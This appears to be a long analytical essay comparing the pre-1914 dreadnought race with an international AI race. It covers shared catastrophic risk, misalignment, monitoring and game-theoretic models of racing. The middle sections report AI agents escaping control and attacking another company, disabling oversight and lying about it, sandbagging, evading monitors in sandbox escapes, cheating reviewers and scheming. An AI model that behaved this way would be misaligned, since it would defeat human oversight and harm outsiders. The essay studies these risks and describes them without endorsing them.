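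Neither side cared much about the total, because the value of a battle fleet depended on the fleet it might have to fight. Winston Churchill, by then the minister for the navy, made this point in a March 1912 speech, printed in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912). If every dreadnought in the world sank that night, he said, "our naval superiority would be greater than it is at the present time", because Britain had so many good older ships. He added that percentages were a measure for peacetime and that subtraction mattered in battle. If a fleet of sixteen and a fleet of ten destroyed each other ship for ship, the larger would have six left and the smaller none.

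Churchill then proposed a holiday from building. He expected Germany to start three capital ships in 1913 and Britain to start five in reply. If Germany started none, it would save between £6 million and £7 million, and Britain would cancel its five. The world would have eight fewer battleships, and neither country would be weaker against the other. Nobody argued for the holiday by saying that eight fewer ships meant eight fewer chances of a disaster at sea for everyone. If every advanced AI system carried a chance of disaster for everyone, the total number of systems would matter even if the ratio between countries stayed the same.

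The two governments came close to agreeing on a ratio. By the end of 1909, Sondhaus calculates, Tirpitz was willing to accept fifteen British ships for every ten German ones, and the Admiralty wanted sixteen. They disagreed on the political terms. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin for two days of talks. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war and to support their claims to more colonies. Haldane wanted a substantial cut in German shipbuilding. Britain already had a secure lead at sea, and a promise of neutrality would have damaged its understandings with France and Russia, so the mission failed and Germany passed another navy law that year.

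In *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), the historian Dirk Bönker thinks such talks never had a chance, because Tirpitz could block any deal and neither government would accept one that put it at a disadvantage. He dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. He may be right about the motives, but Churchill's arithmetic was correct.

### Enemy, owner, cost and war

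The dreadnought was built to harm the enemy. The risk theory depended on this, since a German fleet that could not sink British battleships would have deterred nobody. British planners meant to use their naval superiority to blockade Germany and damage its economy. In both cases people would choose the target, and the harm would fall mainly on the other side. If these had been the only dangers, the usual view of the dreadnought would be correct.

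But a dreadnought was also dangerous to its owner. Each ship stored tons of cordite, the propellant for its guns, in compartments called magazines. On 9 July 1917, the magazines of the British dreadnought HMS Vanguard exploded while it lay at anchor in Scapa Flow, the navy's base in the Orkney Islands. The ship sank almost at once, and 843 of the 845 men aboard died. On 12 July 1918, an explosion aboard the Japanese battleship Kawachi in Tokuyama Bay capsized it in four minutes. More than 600 of the roughly 1,000 men aboard died.

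These were terrible accidents, but the losses were confined to a ship and the people aboard. Vanguard's explosion threw debris onto nearby ships, including a piece of plating about six feet by four that landed on the battleship Bellerophon, but it sank none of them. Two Australian stokers and a Japanese naval observer died because they were on board Vanguard. The damage stopped there because a magazine held a fixed amount of explosive, and once that had burned, nothing in the wreck could spread or do further damage. A similar explosion in a crowded port might have killed many people ashore, but it would still have been a local disaster.

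Accidents of this kind were therefore a hazard to the ship's own navy, not to its rivals. The Japanese navy investigated, suspected arson and then decomposing cordite, and never established the cause with confidence. It tightened its rules on making and handling cordite and went on building battleships. A navy could learn from these accidents because it survived each one. Its enemy had no military reason to help prevent the next. Germany was at war with Britain in July 1917, and the loss of Vanguard slightly improved Germany's position.

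The cost of the race was a much larger burden than the accidents. Vanguard alone cost about £1.6 million. British naval spending rose from £34.3 million in 1907-8 to a planned £38 million in 1909-10, and the German naval budget rose from £13.9 million to £17 million in one year. It reached £22 million by 1911-12, according to Hansard (1912).

Paying for dreadnoughts caused a political crisis in both Britain and Germany in 1909. David Lloyd George, the British finance minister, had opposed the larger building programme and then had to fund it without giving up the government's social reforms. His "People's Budget" of April 1909 raised taxes on high incomes, land and inheritances, with the wealthiest tenth of the population to pay three-quarters of the increase. The House of Lords, which had not rejected a money bill in almost fifty years, voted it down by 350 to 75. The Liberals called an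 election in January 1910, lost a net 98 seats, and passed the budget that April with the support of Irish members. In Germany, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow's tax reform went to the Reichstag in June 1909. The Conservatives in his own coalition helped defeat it, and he resigned in July. The German Empire's debt roughly doubled between 1900 and 1910, though only partly because of the navy.

Each country paid for its own ships, so the cost was not a shared hazard like a pandemic. Each could still impose costs on the other. Churchill reckoned that for every three ships Germany started, Britain started five in response. But those costs arose only because the British government chose to respond, and it could have stopped.

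### The danger of war

War was a danger to both Britain and Germany. It would kill Britons and Germans whichever side had built more dreadnoughts, and it would also reach countries that had built none, such as Belgium. The usual view of the dreadnought is wrong in this respect. Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war of 1914.

Sondhaus makes the strongest claim, that Britain's commitment to win the race, firm by the spring of 1910, made war with Germany inevitable. He writes that German leaders felt unable to back down because they had tied the prestige of their political system to the fleet. He is arguing against Zara Steiner, who treats the race as secondary and traces Britain's entry into the war to diplomacy. Bönker takes a middle position, that the race did not cause the decision for war but spread distrust and left less room for diplomacy. He also thinks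 that losing the race fed a panic among German elites that their country would never be a world power, and that without this panic they would not have taken the risks they took in July 1914. He adds that many historians of the Royal Navy now doubt that Germany was as central to British planning as earlier writers assumed.

The timing counts against Sondhaus, because the race had slackened well before the war. Tirpitz all but admitted in May 1909 that he had lost, telling a colleague that the navy should "stick it out" and hope for better relations. Britain had shown that it would raise taxes to stay ahead, while German governments struggled to raise theirs. Germany also needed money for its army, as Russia was rebuilding its own. In 1912 the German programme dropped from four ships to two, as the 1908 law prescribed. Tirpitz had planned to fill that gap with a new law, but the one he got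 in 1912 added only three ships to the eventual total. According to Hansard (1913), Churchill confirmed in February 1913 that Britain would have its 60 percent superiority in completed dreadnoughts by the end of March. A race that Germany had largely lost two years before the fighting began is unlikely to have made war unavoidable. Bönker's account fits better, because the resentment and fear that shipbuilding produces can last after the building slows.

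The naval race may have contributed to the First World War, but dreadnoughts could not start a war on their own. Ministers and monarchs had to decide on one, and in the summer of 1914 they had several weeks in which they could have decided otherwise. A ship's magazine could explode without anyone deciding that it should, but the explosion endangered only the ship and those near it.

The contrast between dreadnoughts and AI therefore holds for failures of the technology itself, but not for the danger of war, which the naval race brought to both countries and an AI race could bring too. Advanced AI would be a new kind of danger only if a failure could cause harm that nobody chose, as the explosion did, and that spread as far as the harm from the war. Naval history cannot show whether AI systems can fail in that way.

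## In what sense does advanced AI endanger every state, whoever builds it?

Most AI failures don't endanger every state, so the case for treating AI as a shared hazard rests on those that could. If software that balances a country's electricity supply makes a serious mistake, that country loses power, and perhaps a neighbour on the same grid does too. A rival on another continent loses nothing and may gain a little, as Germany did when the British battleship HMS Vanguard blew up in 1917.

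### Who suffers when a system fails

Who gets hurt in an ordinary accident depends on where the system is used, which may not be where it was built. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies three features of the setting that matter: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. If a Brazilian hospital relies on an American model, a flaw in the model can hurt patients in Brazil, which had no part in building it. The damage is still local, unless users in many countries rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once.

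An accident can also help a rival by interrupting the victim's work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident it reported in August 2026. It was not ready to resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer that paused for that long after an accident would lose ground to any competitor that kept working.

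A group that steals a model, or misuses one that anyone can download, can choose victims in any country, including the one where the model was built. If the group commits fraud or breaks into companies, most of the harm falls on its targets. But if it releases a pathogen, the resulting pandemic can reach every country, wherever it starts. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Misuse on that scale is a shared hazard, but a fairly familiar one. Like the nuclear terrorism on Allison's list, it requires people who intend harm, and governments have long experience looking for them.

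While a misaligned AI system runs only on its developer's computers, it is mainly the developer's problem, and someone can switch the computers off. The danger becomes international if the system can copy itself to machines elsewhere, obtain computing power and resist removal. No single government could then shut it down, and the developer's allies and rivals would be equally exposed.

Bengio and colleagues found that models had only parts of this ability. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and the model copied them to new servers when it had the chance. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a weak guide to what the best models can do now.

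Permanent loss of control over an advanced AI would affect everyone. Even if the system never left the country that built it, it could take control of that country's industry and armed forces, and other states would then face a great power that no human governed. Rivalry between states might also help a system escape. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggested that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

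| Failure | Who suffers | Effect on a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in one country's infrastructure | The country using the system, perhaps its neighbours | Little harm, possibly a gain |
| Theft or misuse by a non-state group | The group's targets, or everyone if the weapon spreads | Depends on the target and the weapon |
| Misaligned system that spreads beyond its developer | Owners of connected computers in any country | Harm, though perhaps less than the builder's |
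| Permanent loss of control | Everyone | As bad as for the builder |

Not every catastrophic risk from AI is shared by all states. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways in which AI might kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad. Takeover by a misaligned AGI would endanger every state. A gradual takeover might too, even if each system did what its users wanted, because competition could push people to hand over one decision after another until they couldn't take them back. A state that used an obedient AGI to dominate the world would harm everyone except itself, which is an extreme relative gain. A war to stop a rival from getting AGI would be a shared danger only in the way that the war of 1914 was. Rapid change might also wear down institutions until they collapsed, and the countries that had adopted AI fastest would probably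 suffer first.

### How a state's own system could turn against it

Misalignment starts with ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, so a system can score well without doing what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave feedback on a model's answers. The model got better at convincing them that its answers were correct without getting better at producing correct answers.

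Suppose a ministry trained a system to defend its networks and gave it a higher score the fewer intrusions it reported. The system could raise its score by stopping intrusions or by failing to report them. Even if it understood that the ministry wanted intrusions stopped, Rendall and colleagues point out that it might still follow the objective its designers gave it instead of the one they meant.

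Training can also go wrong when the score is well chosen. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, getting the coin and going to that spot had earned exactly the same reward, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which one the agent had learned. Developers of large models have the same problem, but they don't know in advance which situations will reveal a difference between the goal they intended and the one the model learned. Testing also helps less than it once did, because recent models often recognise a test, and a model that behaves well when it recognises one may behave differently in use.

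A wrong goal becomes dangerous in a capable system because more money, computers or influence would help the system achieve almost any goal, and it can do nothing once people have switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to prevent people from correcting it, even if it were not conscious and disliked no one. Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill lies in the path of a hydroelectric project run by an engineer who has nothing against ants.

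Researchers have seen the first two problems, bad scores and wrongly learned goals, in experiments. The claim about power rests more on argument. It applies to a system that plans far ahead and has preferences about how the world turns out, and much less to one that aims only to finish its current task. One philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute this, and that a system might know what is right and not act on it. They also cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all.

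This reasoning applies whichever country trains the system. A government can choose the objective, but it can't confirm by inspection that the system has learned it. Governments may even increase the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect the most powerful systems to come from states that want more international influence. Such states would train their systems to be good at gaining power, which would make a system with the wrong goal much more dangerous.

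### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More than 100 experts contributed to the assessment that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. According to the assessment, people could lose control of AI systems only if the systems were able to undermine that control, tended to use that ability, and were in a setting that gave them the opportunity.

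The evidence then came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it afterwards. Other models did worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of escaping control because they could not work on their own for long enough.

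Events that summer made part of this judgement out of date. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing in July escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

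The incident falls between a private hazard and a shared one. It harmed a company that had not built the agents, and an attack over the internet could just as easily have reached a company abroad. But OpenAI and outside investigators were publishing reports on it by the end of August, so it was far from a permanent loss of control.

AISI had a similar incident. While testing agents' hacking ability, the institute gave them internet access, since a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

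It is harder to say how common such behaviour is. Researchers use "scheming" for the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and critics of laboratory tests for scheming say the scenarios are artificial and sometimes push a model into playing an evil AI. The tests are also a poor guide to how often models scheme. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that giving agents a long-term goal increased scheming more than anything else, but it included only scenarios in which at least one model schemed.

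In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of ordinary AI use that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, mostly conversations with chatbots and records of agents at work. They identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as lying to users, getting round safeguards or ignoring direct instructions. Some incidents caused harm, including the loss of important files, but none was catastrophic.

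The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted only incidents that people chose to post, out of an unknown number of uses of AI, so the figures can't show that a typical model became more likely to scheme.

### Watching the systems, and repairing them

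Developers who can't be sure what a model has learned can still watch what it does. Often they have one AI model monitor another's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. It found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

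One such property is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. A monitor that reads this reasoning will miss anything the model works out without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

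The researchers also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45 percent excludes refusals, which made up 64 percent of the model's runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The researchers asked the models to escape, so the experiment doesn't show that they would try it unasked.

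Perhaps more worryingly, in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved", and the institute considers oversight more important for that reason.

Work on alignment itself has had some success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research. They chose ten failures, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the user wants). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes,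 checked the score and tried again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour a method had closed. If the original model scored *b* on a test and the retrained model scored *s*, with 1 as a perfect score, the fraction was (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). Chen and colleagues combined the fractions from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. If a method brought no improvement on just one of the tests, its overall score was zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one narrow symptom.

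The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose their own methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed something. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts.

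The study is good news about failures that someone already knows how to measure, and Chen and colleagues chose these ten for that reason. They distinguish such failures from problems where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass. Finding a hidden goal in a superintelligence would be one of those harder problems. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, sometimes by hiding a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs in which they detected cheating, but anyone who relies on AI to align AI will have to keep checking the automated researchers too.

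### The case for doubt

Probably the best sceptical case is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who also contributed to the assessment by Bengio and colleagues. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They argue that a new ability in a laboratory doesn't transform a hospital or a power company until people have built products around it and reorganised their work. This takes decades, and it takes longest where mistakes are dangerous.

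Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system can do only what people give it the means to do, and that people would not put it in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in lesser jobs. A system that took its instructions in a disastrously literal way would fail in those earlier jobs. Engineers can also control a machine they don't fully trust in many ways, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-outs. If they are right, most AI accidents will be private or local, and each country can deal with its own much as it deals with unsafe aircraft or medicines.

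The argument about slow adoption is strong, but only for systems in use across the economy. A system could escape from a laboratory before hospitals and power companies had reorganised to use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and AISI's agents also went wrong in a test. The argument about trust has a similar weakness, because a good record in lesser jobs is reassuring only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes are higher or when it believes nobody is checking. AISI's results make that harder to assume. In AISI's test, people also gave agents internet access before they knew how the agents would use it, and competition may encourage more of this.

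The sceptics are still right about a good deal. The summer's incidents led to investigations, a pause and tighter controls, which is how people have made other technologies safer. An escaped system would also have to survive against defenders, many of them using AI themselves. Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to control a superintelligence to gorillas trying to control humans, but the comparison holds only if greater intelligence would bring overwhelming power, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

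The political scientist James Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define a superintelligence if it is, by hypothesis, something people cannot now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the difficulty as a reason for calm, but it doesn't show that the threat is likely.

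Today's systems sometimes break rules to complete a task, and in a few cases they have harmed outsiders. Some can recognise tests, and some can evade a weak monitor when researchers ask them to. None of these studies found a system that kept its own goal from one job to the next or withstood a determined effort to shut it down. The fear of superintelligence depends on the further claims that the faults will survive as systems become more capable, that goals will become long-term, and that a sufficiently clever system could defeat everyone trying to stop it, including people with other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues found the evidence insufficient to say whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control. The incidents since then make it easier to believe that the faults will persist, but they provide much less evidence about whether an AI system could overpower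 a prepared world.

Expert opinion does not settle the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of respondents also saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Those dates are now largely outdated, since many researchers have come to expect AGI within a decade. The 40 percent figure also does not show how many respondents expected AI to gain power, because a system might seek power and fail to get it.

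In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They gave no average estimate. They traced the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

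## How does a shared hazard change the incentive to race?

A shared hazard can give a state good reason not to start a race but little reason to stay out once its rival has started one. Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, but a game with two states and two choices each is enough to work out what different probabilities would imply. The numbers in the game are illustrations, not estimates for the United States and China.

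Each state decides whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. A state that races alone wins and gains *W* = 10, while the other loses *L* = 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect (10 − 20)/2 = −5.

Racing also brings a chance of disaster, which is *p*₁ if one state races and *p*₂ if both do. A disaster costs each state *D* = 100 and replaces the other results, so a state that won the race and then lost control of its AI would get −100, not −90. On average, a state can expect these results:

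| What the state does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Races alone | (1 − *p*₁)·*W* − *p*₁·*D* |
| Holds back while the other races | −(1 − *p*₁)·*L* − *p*₁·*D* |
| Races against a racer | (1 − *p*₂)·(*W* − *L*)/2 − *p*₂·*D* |

### A race with little or no danger

With no hazard at all, the game looks like this. In each cell, State A's result comes first.

| No hazard | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
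| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −20 | −5, −5 |

State A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −5 instead of −20 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get −5, although both would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The dreadnought race was roughly like this, since Britain and Germany could have saved money by stopping together but neither wanted to stop alone. Magazine explosions were too rare and too local to change that incentive.

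Now suppose that racing brings a 5 percent chance of disaster, whether one state races or both do.

| 5% shared hazard | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −24, 4.5 |
| **A races** | 4.5, −24 | −9.75, −9.75 |

Each state now loses almost twice as much from the race, but neither has a reason to behave differently, because each still does better by racing whether the other races or holds back. On these numbers, an adviser who believed in a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe could recommend racing and be right about the state's own interest.

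### Deciding whether to start

The choice changes once the danger is large enough to outweigh the prize. If the rival is holding back, a state does better to hold back too when

*p*₁·*D* > (1 − *p*₁)·*W*.

The left side is the expected loss from a disaster and the right side is the expected value of winning. The two are equal when *p*₁ = *W*/(*W* + *D*), which here is 10/110, or about 9.1 percent.

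The loss *L* does not appear in this condition because a state cannot lose to a rival that isn't racing. Fear of losing is therefore no reason to race against such a rival. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, makes the same point about a very similar game. It does matter how bad a disaster would be compared with winning. If *D* were 1,000 instead of 100, a 1 percent risk would be enough to make restraint the better reply. Two governments could therefore agree about the probability and still choose differently because one cared more about the disaster.

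At 20 percent, again the same for one racer or two, the risk is well above the 9.1 percent threshold.

| 20% shared hazard | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −36, −12 |
| **A races** | −12, −36 | −24, −24 |

Racing alone now yields −12, so neither state wants to start. But if B races anyway, A gets −24 by racing and −36 by holding back. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

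Diplomacy has better prospects in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so the promise means little without enforcement. A state in an assurance game has no reason to cheat if it believes its rival's promise. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, find that talks can help prevent an arms race in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in an assurance game, a promise may be hard to believe, because a government planning to race would also want its rival to hold back and so has reason to make the same promise.

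### Total risk and added risk

A state whose rival is already racing has a different calculation to make. It does better to race as well when

(1 − *p*₂)·(*W* − *L*)/2 − *p*₂·*D* > −(1 − *p*₁)·*L* − *p*₁·*D*.

The left side is the expected result of joining the race, and the right side is that of staying out. The harm from a disaster appears on both sides because a state that stays out is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. The decision therefore depends much less on the total risk of disaster than on *p*₂ − *p*₁, the risk that the second racer adds.

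If joining the race adds no risk, the disaster terms cancel and joining is better unless disaster is certain. Even at a total risk of 90 percent, racing yields −90.5 and holding back −92. Both results are very bad, but a state that can't lower the risk by holding back may as well compete for what it could gain in the 10 percent chance that no disaster happens. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this to living in half of a house that may be dangerously flammable, where sitting in the dark won't save the house if the neighbour lights candles.

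The argument changes if a second racer makes a disaster more likely. Suppose it raises the risk from 20 percent to 40.

| 20% with one racer, 40% with two | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −36, −12 |
| **A races** | −12, −36 | −43, −43 |

If the other state races, racing now yields −43 and holding back still yields −36. Holding back is now the best choice whatever the other state does, so neither state needs a promise from the other. If the first racer creates a 20 percent risk, this happens once a second racer raises the total risk above about 32.6 percent.

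People who favour racing often say that the other side will build the technology anyway. In this game, that is a good argument if the second racer adds little risk and a bad one if it adds a lot, whatever the total risk.

The risk a second racer would actually add is uncertain. If each state builds its own system, and each system has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. Joining then yields −39.2, slightly worse than staying out. But if developers in both countries use similar methods, their systems may share the same flaws. If that means either both systems are safe or neither is, the second adds no risk. The second may also add no risk if the first superintelligence prevents anyone from completing another.

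Competition could raise the risk from advanced AI, because each state might cut its safety work to finish sooner. How much risk it adds therefore depends partly on governments' choices. A second state's entry into the race would be less dangerous if the first state did not hurry in response than if both dropped safety tests.

The fear of defeat matters when deciding whether to join a race, although it was irrelevant to starting one. If joining raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 40 percent, a loss from defeat of *L* = 20 is too small to justify joining, but any loss above 34 is enough. A government that regarded defeat as half as bad as the disaster would join despite doubling the danger.

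### If only the builder were at risk

A state whose rival is already racing can have less reason to hold back when AI endangers everyone than when it endangers only the state that builds it.

Suppose each state that races has an independent 20 percent chance of an accident in which it loses 100 and nobody else is harmed. If only one state races and it has an accident, it has not won, so the other state gets 0. If both race and only one has an accident, the other wins 10.

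| 20% private hazard for each builder | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −16, −12 |
| **A races** | −12, −16 | −21.6, −21.6 |

A state that races alone gets −12, the same as with the shared hazard. If its rival races, the state gets −16 by holding back and −21.6 by racing. The −21.6 combines a 20 percent chance of the state's own disaster, a 16 percent chance that only the rival fails and the state wins, and a 64 percent chance that both succeed and compete on even terms.

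When the hazard is private, a state that stays out of the race avoids the accident and benefits if its rival has one. Staying out gives no protection from the rival's system when the hazard is shared. If the rival is racing and the hazard is 20 percent, joining lowers a state's payoff by 5.6 when the hazard is private, but raises it by 12 when the hazard is shared and one racer is as dangerous as two. In that shared case the danger is the same whether or not the state joins, so it cancels out of the decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI.

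The next table gives the hazard per builder above which a state does better to hold back.

| Type of hazard | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Private, independent accidents | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Shared, independent accidents | 9.1% | 15.8% |
| Shared, one common cause | 9.1% | Never, short of certain disaster |

The difference between a private and a shared hazard is small if systems fail independently and very large if they fail together. The threshold for a state deciding whether to be the first to race is the same in every row, because only its own system could cause the accident.

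A shared hazard, however, makes an agreement more valuable. With a private hazard of 20 percent, both states would hold back without consulting each other, and an agreement would add nothing. With a shared hazard of 20 percent and no added risk, two racing states could each gain 24 by stopping together, compared with 5 if there were no hazard. Neither would then gain by starting again alone.

A shared hazard also gives a state an interest in making its rival's technology safer. Suppose only B is racing, and help from A would cut the danger of B's system from 20 percent to 10 percent. A's result would improve from −36 to −28. With a private hazard, the same help would worsen A's result from −16 to −18, because B would be more likely to succeed. The United States wanted Soviet warheads to have electronic locks for the same reason that A would help B when the hazard is shared.

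### When the two states disagree about the risk

Governments may disagree about the danger. Suppose state A puts the risk at 2 percent and state B puts it at 20 percent, and both think a second racer does not add to the risk. Each state's result below uses its own estimate.

| A expects 2%, B expects 20% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −21.6, −12 |
| **A races** | 7.8, −36 | −6.9, −24 |

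A, the more confident government, races whatever B does. B is more worried and would prefer mutual restraint, but it can predict that A will race, and in that case it does better to race too. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race, and the other joins even though it is as worried as before. An outside observer could easily conclude that B did not believe its own warnings.

B would stay out if it thought entering would raise the risk from 20 percent to 40 percent. A would then race alone, and B would still face a danger it considered ten times as large as A did.

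Even the confident state would prefer an agreement to a race, since 0 is better than −6.9. But A would gain 7.8 by cheating while B held back, so the agreement would need inspections and a penalty large enough to remove that gain. Alternatively, B could try to persuade A that the risk is above 9.1 percent. A might reasonably be suspicious, because B benefits from A's restraint whether or not the warning is true, so evidence that A could check for itself would be more convincing than B's assurances.

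A worried state may race even if it only suspects that the other is confident. With a 20 percent hazard and no added risk, a state is better off racing if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race. At a 10 percent hazard, just above the threshold for restraint, a 7 percent chance that the rival will race is enough.

The suspicion that others will race can spread. If a few governments would race regardless of the hazard, those that see a 10 percent hazard may race as a precaution. Governments that see a 12 percent hazard then have more potential racers to worry about, so they may race too. Baliga and Sjöström proved that, under some conditions, such a chain can make an arms race certain even if governments that always prefer to arm are very rare.

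*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of the same logic. A hypothetical United States sees a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. The decision depends as much on its estimate of China's intentions as on its estimate of the risk of losing control.

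### What the game leaves out

Real states can respond to each other over time. In the version with no hazard, a state that breaks an agreement gains 10 once. If its rival then races in every later round, the state that cheated gets −5 in each one, so cheating leaves it worse off overall if it expects more than two later rounds. But *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that developing AGI may be a one-time event, leaving no later round in which to punish cheating. Retaliation also requires a state to notice the cheating, and laboratories can hide their best systems for a while.

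The game also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although several companies may be racing within it. Suppose five companies each build a system with an independent 20 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster. The total risk is about 67 percent, but the fifth company adds only 8 percentage points. As more companies join the race, the total risk rises, but each has less reason to think that its own restraint would help. A company may also care less than a government about harm to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

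States could also take a middle course between racing at full speed and holding back, by continuing development while spending more on safety. Suppose both race, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and A can cut its own system's risk of disaster from 20 percent to 10 percent by working more slowly. Slowing down is worthwhile for A as long as its chance of winning stays above about 34 percent. A state could therefore accept a considerable disadvantage in the race for the sake of safety, though it would accept less if the improvement in safety were smaller or it feared defeat more.

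The thresholds look precise only because the game supplies exact numbers. A government that estimated the risk at 8 percent would expect to gain 1.2 by racing alone, but if the true risk were 12 percent, its expected result would be −3.2. Either government can start the race by underestimating the risk, so the more optimistic one decides for both. If the true risk were 12 percent and each government had an independent one-in-four chance of estimating it below the 9.1 percent threshold, there would be about a 44 percent chance that at least one of them would do so.

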